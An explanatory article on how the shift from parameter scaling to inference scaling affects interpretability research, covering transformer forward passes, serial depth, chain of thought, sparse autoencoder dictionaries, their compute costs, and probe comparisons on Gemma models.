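# How the move from parameter scaling to inference scaling changes interpretability research

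## Parameter scaling, inference scaling and what interpretability studies

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Most of the work now concerns large language models, the networks behind chatbots and AI agents. The procedures these models follow come from training, which encodes them in billions of numbers that nobody chose by hand.

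Until about 2024, developers improved language models mainly by making them bigger. In September of that year, OpenAI announced o1, a reasoning model. Developers train such models, largely by reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward), to write out a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI reported in *Learning to reason with LLMs* that o1's results kept improving with more of this training and with more time spent on each question. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the best models have since gained 14 points a year on its capabilities index, compared with 6 for models without such reasoning. Making a model bigger and having it reason for longer give interpretability researchers different things to study, but the difference is hard to see without a rough idea of what happens when a model runs.

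### Weights, activations and the forward pass

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer, which *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes step by step. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that may be thousands of entries long, and adds information about the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, usually dozens. In each layer, an attention step adds to each position's vector a weighted mixture of information from that position and earlier ones, and a feed-forward step then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the last position to choose the next token. One run through the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces one token.

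These matrices contain the model's weights, also called parameters, which are set during training and then stay the same for every prompt. The vectors that the layers compute are called activations, and they vary with the text and the position in it. For example, the model uses the same weights to process a question about France and a question about football, but it computes different activations for each.

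To write a second token, the model runs again on the text with the first token added. In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) compare this to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard whose memory resets every ten seconds. In each interval the person can read the board and add one word, and only what is on the board carries over to the next interval. Real systems do store earlier activations to save work, but as Levy and colleagues point out, the model could recompute everything in that store from the tokens. In this comparison, a chain of thought is the text that builds up on the board before the answer.

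### Two ways to spend more computation

Parameter scaling means improving a model by giving it more weights and correspondingly more training. Inference scaling means using more computation each time someone runs the model, mainly for longer reasoning. One approximation is enough to compare how much computation they require. According to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), a forward pass through a model with N parameters takes about 2N arithmetic operations per token, roughly one multiplication and one addition for each weight.

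A model with 1 trillion parameters that answers a question in 1,000 tokens performs about 2 × 10¹² × 10³ = 2 × 10¹⁵ operations. A model with 100 billion parameters that answers in 10,000 tokens performs about the same number, 2 × 10¹¹ × 10⁴ = 2 × 10¹⁵, but a researcher trying to explain its answer has a tenth as many weights and ten times as many token positions to study.

The total amount of activation data also changes, but by less than either of those figures suggests. The number of weights grows with the number of layers times the square of the vectors' length, while the number of activations per token grows only with layers times length. If the smaller model is shallower and narrower by the same factor, it computes a little over a fifth as many activation values per token, and about twice as many in total over ten times the tokens.

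In practice, attention adds computation that rises with the length of the text and matches the 2N term once the text has about twelve times as many tokens as the vectors have entries. For vectors of 10,000 entries that happens at 120,000 tokens, so very long chains of thought take more computation than the simple sum implies. The simple 2N rule also assumes a dense model, which uses all its weights on every token, but many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only a portion. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) built an example with 91 billion parameters, of which 11 billion are active for any one token. The computation needed to run it depends on the 11 billion active parameters, but there are still 91 billion to explain.

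Equal inference computation also doesn't imply equal ability. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) estimates that ten times the inference often helps roughly as much as three to ten times the pre-training computation. Training takes about 6N operations per token of training text, so a model with ten times the parameters, trained on ten times the text, takes a hundred times the computation to train. By that estimate, the trillion-parameter model should be better than the smaller one. But the estimate is an average, and the benefit varies widely between tasks. Forethought expects inference scaling to help most where a solution can be checked objectively or takes many steps, as in mathematics and programming.

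### What interpretability researchers look for

Mechanistic interpretability is the part of the field that studies the computation inside a network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) sets a demanding standard for understanding a network. Researchers must be able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely. Some researchers reverse engineer the network by splitting it into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing that hypothesis. Others start with a human concept and search the network for whatever corresponds to it.

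Splitting a network into parts is hard because a single neuron, which is one entry in a layer's activations, often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are concepts or properties that a model represents, typically as a direction in its activations (a pattern across many neurons). A layer can hold more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Much of the field's effort has gone into sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry matches one feature.

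A circuit is a group of components that together carry out a task. The standard example is completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which a model should continue with "Mary". In the small model GPT-2, researchers found attention components that detect the repeated name, others that suppress it, and others that copy the remaining name to the output.

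A probe is a small classifier trained to read one chosen property from the activations, such as whether a statement is true. Probes are easy to run and take little compute, but Sharkey and colleagues warn that they detect correlations. A property can be readable from the activations without affecting what the model does next.

Most of this work studies activations, the vectors that a model computes on particular texts, although people often describe it as looking at the model's weights. Dictionaries and probes both use these vectors, and *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) reports that the field has advanced mainly through such methods. Activations show what a model represented on the texts it was run on, but they do not directly show which weights created or used a feature, or how those weights would behave on other texts.

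Analysing the weights themselves would look more like *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), which splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple matrices. Each simple matrix picks out one direction in the incoming activations and adds one direction to the outgoing ones. An optimisation procedure finds matrices that add up to the original weights, with only a few needed on any given text. It should be possible to remove the rest in any combination, even one chosen to do the most damage, without changing the output on that text much. After decomposing a model this way, Bushnaq and colleagues manually edited the part that predicts emotions.

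That model had 67 million parameters and four layers. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) studied models as large as Qwen-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, but its evaluation on that model covered a single matrix, split into 36,864 pieces. The method also needed activations, because a matrix can be split in many ways and the weights alone do not determine which split matches what the model does. So the tenfold reduction in weights from the earlier example helps today's researchers mostly indirectly, to the extent that a smaller model's activations are also easier to describe.

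### Serial depth

Longer reasoning also changes which algorithms a model can run. Thousands of operations run in parallel within a layer, but the layers run one after another, and the number of layers is fixed. A forward pass therefore has the same number of consecutive steps however hard the question is.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues made this precise with a measure called opaque serial depth, which is the longest chain of dependent operations that a system can perform without going through something people can read, such as a token. They count elementary operations. Adding n numbers, for example, takes about log₂ n steps, because pairs can be added at the same time. For Google's open Gemma 3 models, they calculated upper bounds of 4,490 steps for the version with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion, so the larger model has 27 times the parameters but a bound only 2.6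 times as high.

In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) used a slightly different count and found that no open model with a written chain of thought had a depth above 17,000. They report that depth per pass has grown slowly and that developers have instead added computational depth through longer written reasoning. Each token a model writes starts another pass, which can build on the result of the previous one. At 4,490 steps per pass, the smallest Gemma can perform up to about 45 million consecutive steps over a chain of 10,000 tokens.

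*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows how the extra steps help. In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained small transformers to work out the combined effect of a long series of shuffles of five objects. Models that had to answer at once mostly scored about 20%, which is chance with five options. Models that wrote down the arrangement after each shuffle solved the task. Models that were trained to predict the intermediate arrangements but could not feed them back into the input did not learn the task well. The benefit came from writing a result down and starting the next pass from it. Extra tokens without content do not have this effect. Li and colleagues cite an earlier finding that models prompted to write a row of dots before the answer did no better than models that answered directly.

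Complexity theory supports the same conclusion. According to the survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta, idealised transformers that answer immediately, with realistic numerical precision, can solve only problems that constant-depth circuits can solve. If the number of tokens they write can grow as a polynomial of the input's length, they can solve everything that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. Most theorists believe this second class of problems is much larger, though nobody has proved it. Extra width is a poor substitute for extra tokens. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) argues that a model of fixed depth would probably have to widen faster than any polynomial to escape the constant-depth limit.

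These theorems concern inputs that grow without limit, so we can't use them to determine which ordinary questions a particular model will get wrong. Measurements are more useful for this. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, tested Qwen-2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, on school mathematics problems. It got 39.9% right when it had to answer directly and 93.8% when it could write out its steps. On a broad knowledge test, its score rose only from 82.0% to 84.4%. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 91.1% in mathematics with written steps, far above the larger model without them, but it could use up to 2,048 tokens, while direct answers were limited to 32.

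Inference scaling makes interpretability harder in one way and easier in another. When a model answers immediately, its whole algorithm runs in one forward pass, and a circuit could in principle describe all of it. When a model reasons for 10,000 tokens, the algorithm runs across 10,000 passes, and no account of a single pass can explain it. But the passes are connected by text that people can read, except in latent reasoning models, which pass vectors from one forward pass to the next instead. Even readable text doesn't fully explain the computation. Levy and colleagues give the example of a program that computes the series 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, each number from the ones before. The program needs the first five numbers to compute 42, but the list doesn't reveal the formula. The program could also add ten to each number when writing it down and subtract ten when reading it back, and still get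 the correct final answer.

Whether the move to inference scaling helps or hurts interpretability research therefore depends on three questions. How much compute does it take to build a dictionary of a model's features, and how much less does a smaller model need? Can methods designed for one forward pass explain a chain of thought that takes thousands of passes? When can people read the chain of thought instead of the activations and trust what they read?

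## 2022 to 2024: the cost of dictionary learning on larger models

In 2023 and 2024, much of the field settled on training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a model's activations to split them into features. The compute this takes depends on the length of the activation vectors, the number of layers researchers cover and the number of features they want to find. The number of weights matters only through its effect on those three, so a model with a tenth as many weights doesn't necessarily take a tenth as much compute to interpret.

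### Superposition

Researchers need a dictionary because of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks on artificial data to find out when this happens. In one test, a network compressed five features into a vector of two numbers and then tried to recover them. When most of the features were present at once, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. As the features became rarer in the data, the network stored more of them in overlapping directions, until it stored all five, arranged like the points of a pentagon.

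The overlap causes interference, because anything that measures one feature also picks up a little of the others. Superposition still works in a large model as long as only a few features are active on any one token. As a rough calculation, two random directions in a space of 8,192 dimensions have a typical overlap of 1/√8,192, or about 0.011, where 1 means they are identical. If 300 other features are active at the same strength, their overlaps partly cancel and leave a typical error of √300 × 0.011, or about 0.19, against a signal of 1. A simple threshold can remove most of an error that small. If 8,192 features were active at once, the error would be as large as the signal.

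### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is an attempt to undo this packing. It takes an activation vector x with d entries, recorded at one place in the model for one token, and rewrites it with a dictionary of n directions, where n is much larger than d. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes a strength for each dictionary entry:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a learned direction, bᵢ is a learned constant, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each strength by that entry's output direction vᵢ and adds up the results:

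x̂ = b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₙvₙ

Training adjusts these numbers so that the reconstruction x̂ is close to x and most of the strengths are zero. If most of the strengths didn't have to be zero, the task would be trivial, because there are more directions than dimensions and therefore countless ways to rebuild any vector.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, enforced the condition with a penalty. Their training procedure minimised the average of

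‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖vᵢ‖

over a large number of tokens. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second charges for every active entry in proportion to its strength. The factor ‖vᵢ‖, the length of the output direction, closes a loophole, because otherwise the optimiser could shrink every strength and lengthen every direction to match. The constant λ sets how much error is acceptable in exchange for fewer active entries.

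This penalty also causes shrinkage, which means it pushes the strengths of active entries below the values that would reconstruct x best. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided shrinkage with TopK, which keeps the k largest strengths, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty. Its drawback is that every token gets exactly k entries, however simple or complicated the token is. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, used JumpReLU, in which each entry has its own learned threshold and the penalty counts active entries regardless of strength.

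None of these training objectives refers to human concepts. Researchers learn what an entry responds to only after training, by looking at the texts that activate it, and there is no list of the model's true features to check the result against.

### Dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Gemma 2

Anthropic's interpretability team showed in 2023 that dictionary learning could find interpretable features in a one-layer transformer. Many researchers doubted it would be affordable on a commercial model. Eight months later, in May 2024, Templeton and colleagues applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model at the time. They trained three dictionaries on one layer halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on a token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

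Many entries matched recognisable concepts. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, although the team had trained the SAE only on text. Another responded to program code that adds numbers. When the researchers set that entry to five times its maximum strength while Sonnet evaluated a function that multiplies 1 by 2, the model answered 3 and described the function as returning a sum, so at least some entries affected the model's output. Most entries also did not closely match any individual neuron. For 82% of the entries that the team checked, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the entry.

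Larger dictionaries made finer distinctions. A single San Francisco entry in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two entries in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Sonnet could list every London borough, but even in the largest dictionary the researchers found entries for only about 60% of them. Only about 12 million of the largest dictionary's entries were working. The other 65% never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 2% in the smallest dictionary.

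OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4 followed in June 2024. Gao and colleagues trained 16 million entries on 40 billion tokens of activations from a layer five-sixths of the way through the model. They largely solved the problem of dead entries, with only 7% dead at the end, by starting each entry's encoder direction parallel to its output direction and adding a loss term that trained inactive entries to reconstruct some of the remaining error. The team had to split the dictionary into 512 parts to train it, and still lacked the compute to continue until the error stopped falling.

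Gao and colleagues also found a more informative way to measure what a dictionary misses. They replaced GPT-4's real activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. They then estimated that training a model to predict text as well as GPT-4 did with the reconstruction would take about 10% of the compute OpenAI had used to pre-train GPT-4. A researcher who examined only the reconstruction would therefore be studying a considerably weaker model. The same dictionary scored 98.2% on the measure used in earlier papers, which compares the damage with the effect of replacing the activations with zeros. Using zeros does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction can score well.

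Adding entries to a dictionary reduces its error slowly. Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries until the error leveled off, then fitted a formula that predicts this error from the number of entries and the number active per token. With 32 active entries per token, the formula predicts that a dictionary of 1 million entries leaves about 36% unexplained, and one of 16 million leaves 30%. About 20% would remain however many entries the dictionary had, and halving the error above that 20% would take about 70 times as many entries. Gao and colleagues suggest that some of the remaining error may be unstructured noise, or structure that a sum of directions can't represent.

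OpenAI researchers also trained dictionaries on a series of models of increasing size that shared GPT-4's design. With the same number of active entries, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and the error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. This is the most direct evidence from the period that parameter scaling makes dictionary learning harder. But OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, so outsiders can't calculate how many extra entries each additional billion parameters requires.

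Both projects covered one layer of a private model. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, released in August 2024, covered every layer of the open models Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at three places in each layer, plus three layers of the 27B version. Lieberum and colleagues trained more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting versions with different levels of sparsity, on 4 to 16 billion tokens each. Most had between 16,000 and 131,000 entries, far fewer than the Sonnet and GPT-4 dictionaries. The main set had about 30 million entries in total, though many probably overlapped.

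Training the sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in Gemma Scope took more than 20% of the computation that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3, and about 20 pebibytes of stored activations. Gemma 2 9B has activation vectors of 3,584 numbers, so 8 billion tokens at four bytes per number fill about 100 tebibytes for one site in one layer. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing the data for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating it by running the model again. Reading the data back fast enough was also difficult. SAEs are so shallow that they finish each training step quickly, and a single SAE needed more than a gibibyte of activations per second.

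### What it would cost to cover a whole model

No one had published an equally complete set for a model of 70 billion parameters by then, but a simple calculation gives its rough size. An SAE with n entries on activations of width d has n × d weights in its encoder and the same number in its decoder, or about 2 × n × d parameters in all. Suppose the model has 80 layers and a width of 8,192, which is typical for a dense model of that size, and each layer gets one dictionary of 2²⁰ entries, about a million. Each dictionary then has about 17 billion parameters, and all 80 together have about 1.4 trillion, about twenty times as many as the model itself.

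Training the dictionaries still takes far less compute than training the model, because they need far less data. At six operations per parameter per token, training 1.4 trillion dictionary parameters on 10 billion tokens takes about 8 × 10²² operations. Training the 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10²⁴, so the dictionaries need roughly 1.3% as much compute.

This illustrative estimate rests on generous assumptions: one place per layer, one level of sparsity, no failed runs, and a million entries being enough. A project with Gemma Scope's three places per layer and roughly five levels of sparsity would need fifteen times the computation, or about 20% of that used to train the model. The estimate also leaves out storage, which at four bytes per number would be about 26 petabytes, and the computation to generate the activations, which is small. Better software could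 reduce the total. Since nearly all the strengths are zero, a program can skip most of the multiplications, and only the encoder's first pass still needs all n entries. Gao and colleagues calculate that this could in theory reduce the computation by a factor of up to six, which would lower the 1.3% to about 0.2%.

The total for the hypothetical 70-billion-parameter model is at least realistic in scale. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so by the same formula 20% of its training computation is about 6 × 10²² operations, which is close to that total.

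Using trained dictionaries also takes computation, and the amount grows with the length of the reasoning. The encoder performs about 2 × n × d operations per layer to find which entries are active on a token. In the illustration, that is 1.4 trillion operations per token for all 80 layers, ten times what the model itself needs to process the token. Reading a single layer takes about 12% of the computation of a forward pass. A laboratory trains each dictionary once but must run the encoder on every token it examines, and a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens per question.

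### How the cost grows with the model

If developers make dense models deeper in proportion to their width d, the number of parameters N grows as d³, so width and depth both grow as N^(1/3). At a fixed n and a fixed number of training tokens, the computation needed to train a dictionary for one layer is proportional to d, and the number of layers also grows in proportion to d. The total computation for all layers therefore grows as N^(1/3) × N^(1/3) = N^(2/3). A model with ten times the parameters needs about 4.6 times the computation for its dictionaries.

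This makes it easier to keep up with parameter scaling, but it also limits how much compute a switch to smaller models can save. In the earlier comparison, the model with 100 billion parameters generates ten times as many tokens as the model with 1 trillion. Training dictionaries for the smaller model takes 4.6 times less compute, but running them over its whole answer takes about twice as much.

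The rule holds only if a million entries work as well for a large model as for a small one, and the results from Sonnet and GPT-4 both suggest that they don't. Templeton and colleagues found that a dictionary with N working entries usually had one for a given concept only if the concept appeared at least about once in every N tokens of the training text. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would therefore need a dictionary with around a billion working entries. A larger model that has learned rarer facts would need a larger dictionary to cover them.

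Dictionaries with more entries also need more training data. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to train a dictionary on GPT-4 grew as n^0.65, where n is the number of entries. Training compute is proportional to entries times tokens, so it grows as n^1.65. If n grows as N^a, where N is the model's size, the compute needed to cover every layer grows as N^(2/3 + 1.65a). The table shows the increase for a model ten times larger.

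| How the number of entries grows | Total cost grows as | Increase for a model 10 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | N^0.67 | 4.6 times |
| In proportion to width | N^1.22 | 16 times |
| In proportion to parameters | N^2.32 | 207 times |

Training a model with ten times as many parameters takes 10 times as much compute on the same text, or 100 times as much if the developer also uses ten times the text. The compute for dictionary learning grows faster than the number of parameters if the larger model needs more than about 1.6 times as many dictionary entries. If it needs more than about 6.4 times as many, the compute for dictionary learning also grows faster than the compute for training on ten times the text.

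In 2025, Sharkey and colleagues left open whether the relative cost of dictionary learning grows sub-linearly or supra-linearly with model size. On this calculation, the answer depends almost entirely on *a*, which nobody has measured well. Gao and colleagues showed that *a* is above zero, at least for a fixed reconstruction error. The calculation also assumes that the exponent of 0.65 carries over to other models and larger dictionaries. Gao and colleagues expect this assumption to fail eventually, because the amount of relevant text per entry would keep shrinking. Templeton and colleagues assumed a less favourable relation, in which data must grow in proportion to the number of entries.

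Trying to capture every feature increases the compute required far more than moving to a larger model does. If the 70-billion-parameter model needed a billion dictionary entries per layer, the same formulas imply that covering it would take about 1,000 times the compute used to train the model with the exponent of 0.65, and about 12,000 times if data must grow in proportion. Sparse software would reduce this by at most a factor of six. Templeton and colleagues gave no number, but they also thought that finding all the features in every layer of Sonnet would take much more compute than training the model had, and that their dictionaries were probably orders of magnitude too small to capture them all. Like Gao and colleagues, they hoped that splitting the SAE into specialised parts, only some of which run on each token, would make much larger dictionaries practical.

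Mixture-of-experts models also break the N^(2/3) rule. A developer can add experts without widening the activation vectors or adding layers, so N can grow several times over while a dictionary of fixed size takes the same compute. But the compute needed to train the model scales with its active parameters, not its total. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example, 11 billion of the 91 billion parameters are active, so the dictionaries would take about eight times as much compute relative to training as they would in a dense model with the same total parameters, width and depth. The extra experts may also store more knowledge, in which case n has to grow even though d and the number of layers stay the same.

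### Labels and missing features

A trained dictionary is a list of numbered directions with no descriptions of what they mean. When a dictionary has millions of entries, researchers use another language model to describe them. They give the model passages that activate an entry, and it generates a description. A second step tests whether the description predicts where the entry activates on new text.

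The 80 dictionaries in the illustration would have 84 million entries to describe. If a 70-billion-parameter model read 2,000 tokens for each, writing the descriptions would take about 2 × 10²² operations, more than a quarter of what it took to train the dictionaries. Testing the descriptions properly takes more computation. Gao and colleagues describe an entry that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A description that covers every use of "stop" includes all the cases where the entry activates, and an existing scoring method rated it highly, although it would be wrong on most sentences that contain the word. Catching such errors requires checking a description against many texts where the entry is inactive. Gao and colleagues found this extremely expensive with GPT-4 as the judge, so they used a method that needs less computation but can express only short patterns of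 words. Entries become more specific as dictionaries grow, which makes overly broad descriptions a bigger problem.

Labels based on the strongest examples can mislead for a similar reason. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique from 2024, objects to the name "Golden Gate Bridge feature" because the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge when that entry is active. The name fits the strong activations but gives readers false confidence about the weak ones. Averaging over entries can also hide problems. A dictionary's average entry could look excellent if most entries stood for particular pairs of words, which are easy to describe, even if a small number of constantly active entries carried everything else and meant nothing to a reader.

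A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the dictionary contains the model's own features. Nobody can check this in real models, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used synthetic data, where the true features are known. It found that three out of four leading SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. Synthetic data may differ from language model activations in ways that affect this result, but the finding is still a serious problem for any cost estimate that uses reconstruction error to decide when a dictionary is large enough, including the estimates above.

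Features may also be spread across several layers, which Templeton and colleagues call cross-layer superposition. They studied the running total that each layer adds to, partly because it already combines contributions from earlier layers. But a feature that later layers complete would still appear there only in part. Separate dictionaries for each layer can therefore miss such features, even if every dictionary is large.

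### Do dictionaries beat simpler methods?

By early 2025 the costs were clear enough that researchers wanted evidence of practical benefits. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, the Google DeepMind interpretability team that had produced Gemma Scope, tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful requests from users. They compared SAEs with a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the model's activations.

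The team trained both methods on 4,046 prompts, using activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Some harmful prompts came with a jailbreak, which is text meant to get around the model's refusal training. Some prompts contained harmful text but made a harmless request, such as counting its words. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks and disguises that had not appeared in training. The team expected the SAE to have an advantage on this test because, if its entries were the concepts that the model uses, a classifier restricted to a few of them should ignore accidental patterns in the training prompts.

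The linear probe instead generalized better, scoring 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 means that every harmful prompt ranks above every harmless one. The best single dictionary entry didn't separate even the training prompts well. A classifier with about 20 entries did, and it also worked well on new prompts of the same kind, but it was distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed about half the gap.

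Smith and colleagues then trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions to test whether they had lost information. On familiar prompts, the probes scored only about 0.002 lower than before. On unfamiliar prompts, the drop was 0.048 with the original Gemma Scope SAEs and 0.039 after the extra training. The reconstructions had lost information relevant to harmful intent, which became visible only on unfamiliar prompts.

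The SAEs did help to expose a flaw in the data. An entry for question marks was among the best at telling the two sets of prompts apart, which revealed that only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers corrected the data before the comparison, so the probe benefited too. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), by Kantamneni and colleagues, found that simpler methods could also uncover such flaws. Across a wide range of classification tasks, SAEs sometimes did best on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team wrote that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they had looked hard enough for a strong competing method.

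Smith and colleagues decided to give basic SAE research a lower priority and suggested that the field had over-invested in it, but they expected SAEs to remain helpful for exploring puzzling behaviour.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected to the inference from this experiment, arguing that even a dictionary containing every concept in the model might not produce classifiers that cope better with unfamiliar prompts. In Marks's view, the experiment instead tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, and there had never been a strong reason to believe that they do. Marks thought a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the dictionary's entries. An earlier project by Marks and other researchers had done this with a classifier that guessed people's professions from biographies and relied partly on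 gender. They removed the entries related to gender without needing any examples labelled by gender. Marks conceded that simply deleting gendered words later turned out to work well on that task too.

Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, answered that this experiment was only one factor in the decision, which also rested on several failed applications and a growing list of technical flaws. But he also thought the size of the gap mattered. People care about detecting harmful intent, he argued, and if a probe can find a useful direction and the SAE can't, then either harmful intent isn't one of the model's concepts or the SAE failed to learn it. Another participant expanded on the first possibility, suggesting that the model might have a concept close to harmful intent that differs from the definition in the test data. A probe fitted to the test data would then match the human definition,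 while an SAE that had correctly found the model's own concept would score worse.

Marks's objection is convincing on what the experiment can prove about the dictionary's quality, but it does less to justify the resources that dictionary learning requires. A linear probe on the 70-billion-parameter model in the illustration would have 8,192 weights and a constant, compared with 17 billion parameters for one dictionary. The probe's size grows only with the model's width, so parameter scaling is hardly an obstacle to monitoring for a known danger if researchers can collect labelled examples.

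Dictionaries keep an advantage where such examples are scarce or where nobody knows what to look for. Templeton and colleagues compared some of their dictionary entries with directions computed from the same few example prompts. They couldn't interpret any of those directions from the texts that activated them, and they couldn't use most of them to steer Sonnet as they had with the entries. Training a dictionary takes a lot of compute, but it happens once, and researchers can then search millions of entries with a few prompts, whereas every probe needs its own data.

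### Gemma Scope 2

DeepMind continued to build dictionaries despite the change of priorities. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a set for all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Every layer has SAEs with about 16,000 and 262,000 entries at three places, and four layers of each model also have an SAE with a million entries. The first Gemma Scope covered only three layers of its 27-billion-parameter model. Google DeepMind (2025) put the total for the new release at about 110 petabytes of stored data and more than 1 trillion trained parameters. That is roughly five times the storage of the first release, although the largest model is the same size.

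The new set also includes transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to predict the output of a layer's feed-forward step from its input. Transcoders let researchers trace how one feature contributes to another, as well as list the features present. To handle features spread over several layers, McDougall and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders. Each entry in a cross-layer transcoder takes its input at one layer and can add to the output of that layer and every later one.

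A cross-layer transcoder needs a separate output direction for every layer an entry can affect, so with n entries at each of 80 layers, it has about 21 times as many parameters as 80 separate SAEs. Its parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers. Under the earlier assumption about depth and width, that means it grows as N rather than N^(2/3), even at a fixed n. With software that exploits sparsity, the number of operations grows only roughly linearly with the number of layers, but the weights still take up as much memory, and McDougall and colleagues had to split them across many devices. They also saved time by starting from dictionaries they had already trained for single layers. Even so, they trained full cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. For the three larger models, each cross-layer dictionary covers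 just four layers.

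## January 2025: would smaller models be easier or harder to interpret?

Building dictionaries takes more compute for larger models, so interpretability researchers had reason to welcome signs that the best models were shrinking. In December 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the leading models had roughly a tenth as many parameters as GPT-4. A week later, OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1. It solved about 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics questions. On its most expensive setting, it cost about $3,000 per task on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. If models could improve by reasoning longer instead of growing, researchers might never have to build dictionaries for the far larger models the earlier trend implied.

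### How Epoch AI estimated the shrinkage

*Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) describes how parameter counts grew from 117 million in GPT-1 to 175 billion in GPT-3 and about 1.8 trillion in GPT-4. If that trend had continued, the largest models would have had close to 10 trillion parameters by the end of 2024. Erdil instead estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4o had around 200 billion and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet around 400 billion.

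Neither company had published a figure, so Erdil estimated size from speed and price. To write a token, a server has to read the model's weights from memory, so a smaller model writes faster on the same hardware and costs less to run. OpenAI delivered 100 to 150 tokens per second to each GPT-4o user and charged $10 per million tokens. GPT-4 Turbo, an earlier model, reached at most about 55 tokens per second at $30 per million, and the original GPT-4 cost $60 per million. Using Epoch's model of serving costs, with Nvidia H200 chips at $3 an hour, Erdil estimated that GPT-4 would have to shrink to about an eighth of its size to run comfortably at more than 100 tokens per second, but thought this could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

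The estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is less well supported. At 60 tokens per second and $15 per million tokens, Anthropic could perhaps have served a model as large as GPT-4 and broken even, so the lower estimate depends on the assumption that Anthropic was making a profit. Open models gave some independent support, since Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, and Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion, both did better on benchmarks overall than the original GPT-4.

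Erdil gave four reasons for the change. Demand had grown so quickly that running models became a large part of their total cost, which favoured small models trained on extra text, often with a larger model's outputs as examples (distillation). Developers had also adopted DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla scaling laws, which recommend fewer parameters and more text for a given training budget than earlier laws. Long reasoning made fast, cheap tokens more valuable. Finally, developers wanted to generate training data with their own models, which also takes many tokens.

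Long reasoning is only one of these causes. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, four months before o1, so much of the drop came before anyone could buy access to a reasoning model. The drop is therefore weak evidence that reasoning can replace size.

### Fewer parameters or denser packing

In January 2025, AI safety researchers discussed, without reaching a conclusion, whether inference scaling would make models easier or harder to interpret. They compared two hypothetical models of equal ability, a smaller one that reasons at length and a larger one that relies on its size. The smaller model might be easier to interpret because techniques such as labelling every neuron take less work when there are fewer neurons. But if the two models learned from the same data and perform equally well, they might also represent about the same number of features. The smaller one would then have to pack them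 into fewer dimensions, and superposition could become a bigger obstacle than the number of parameters had been.

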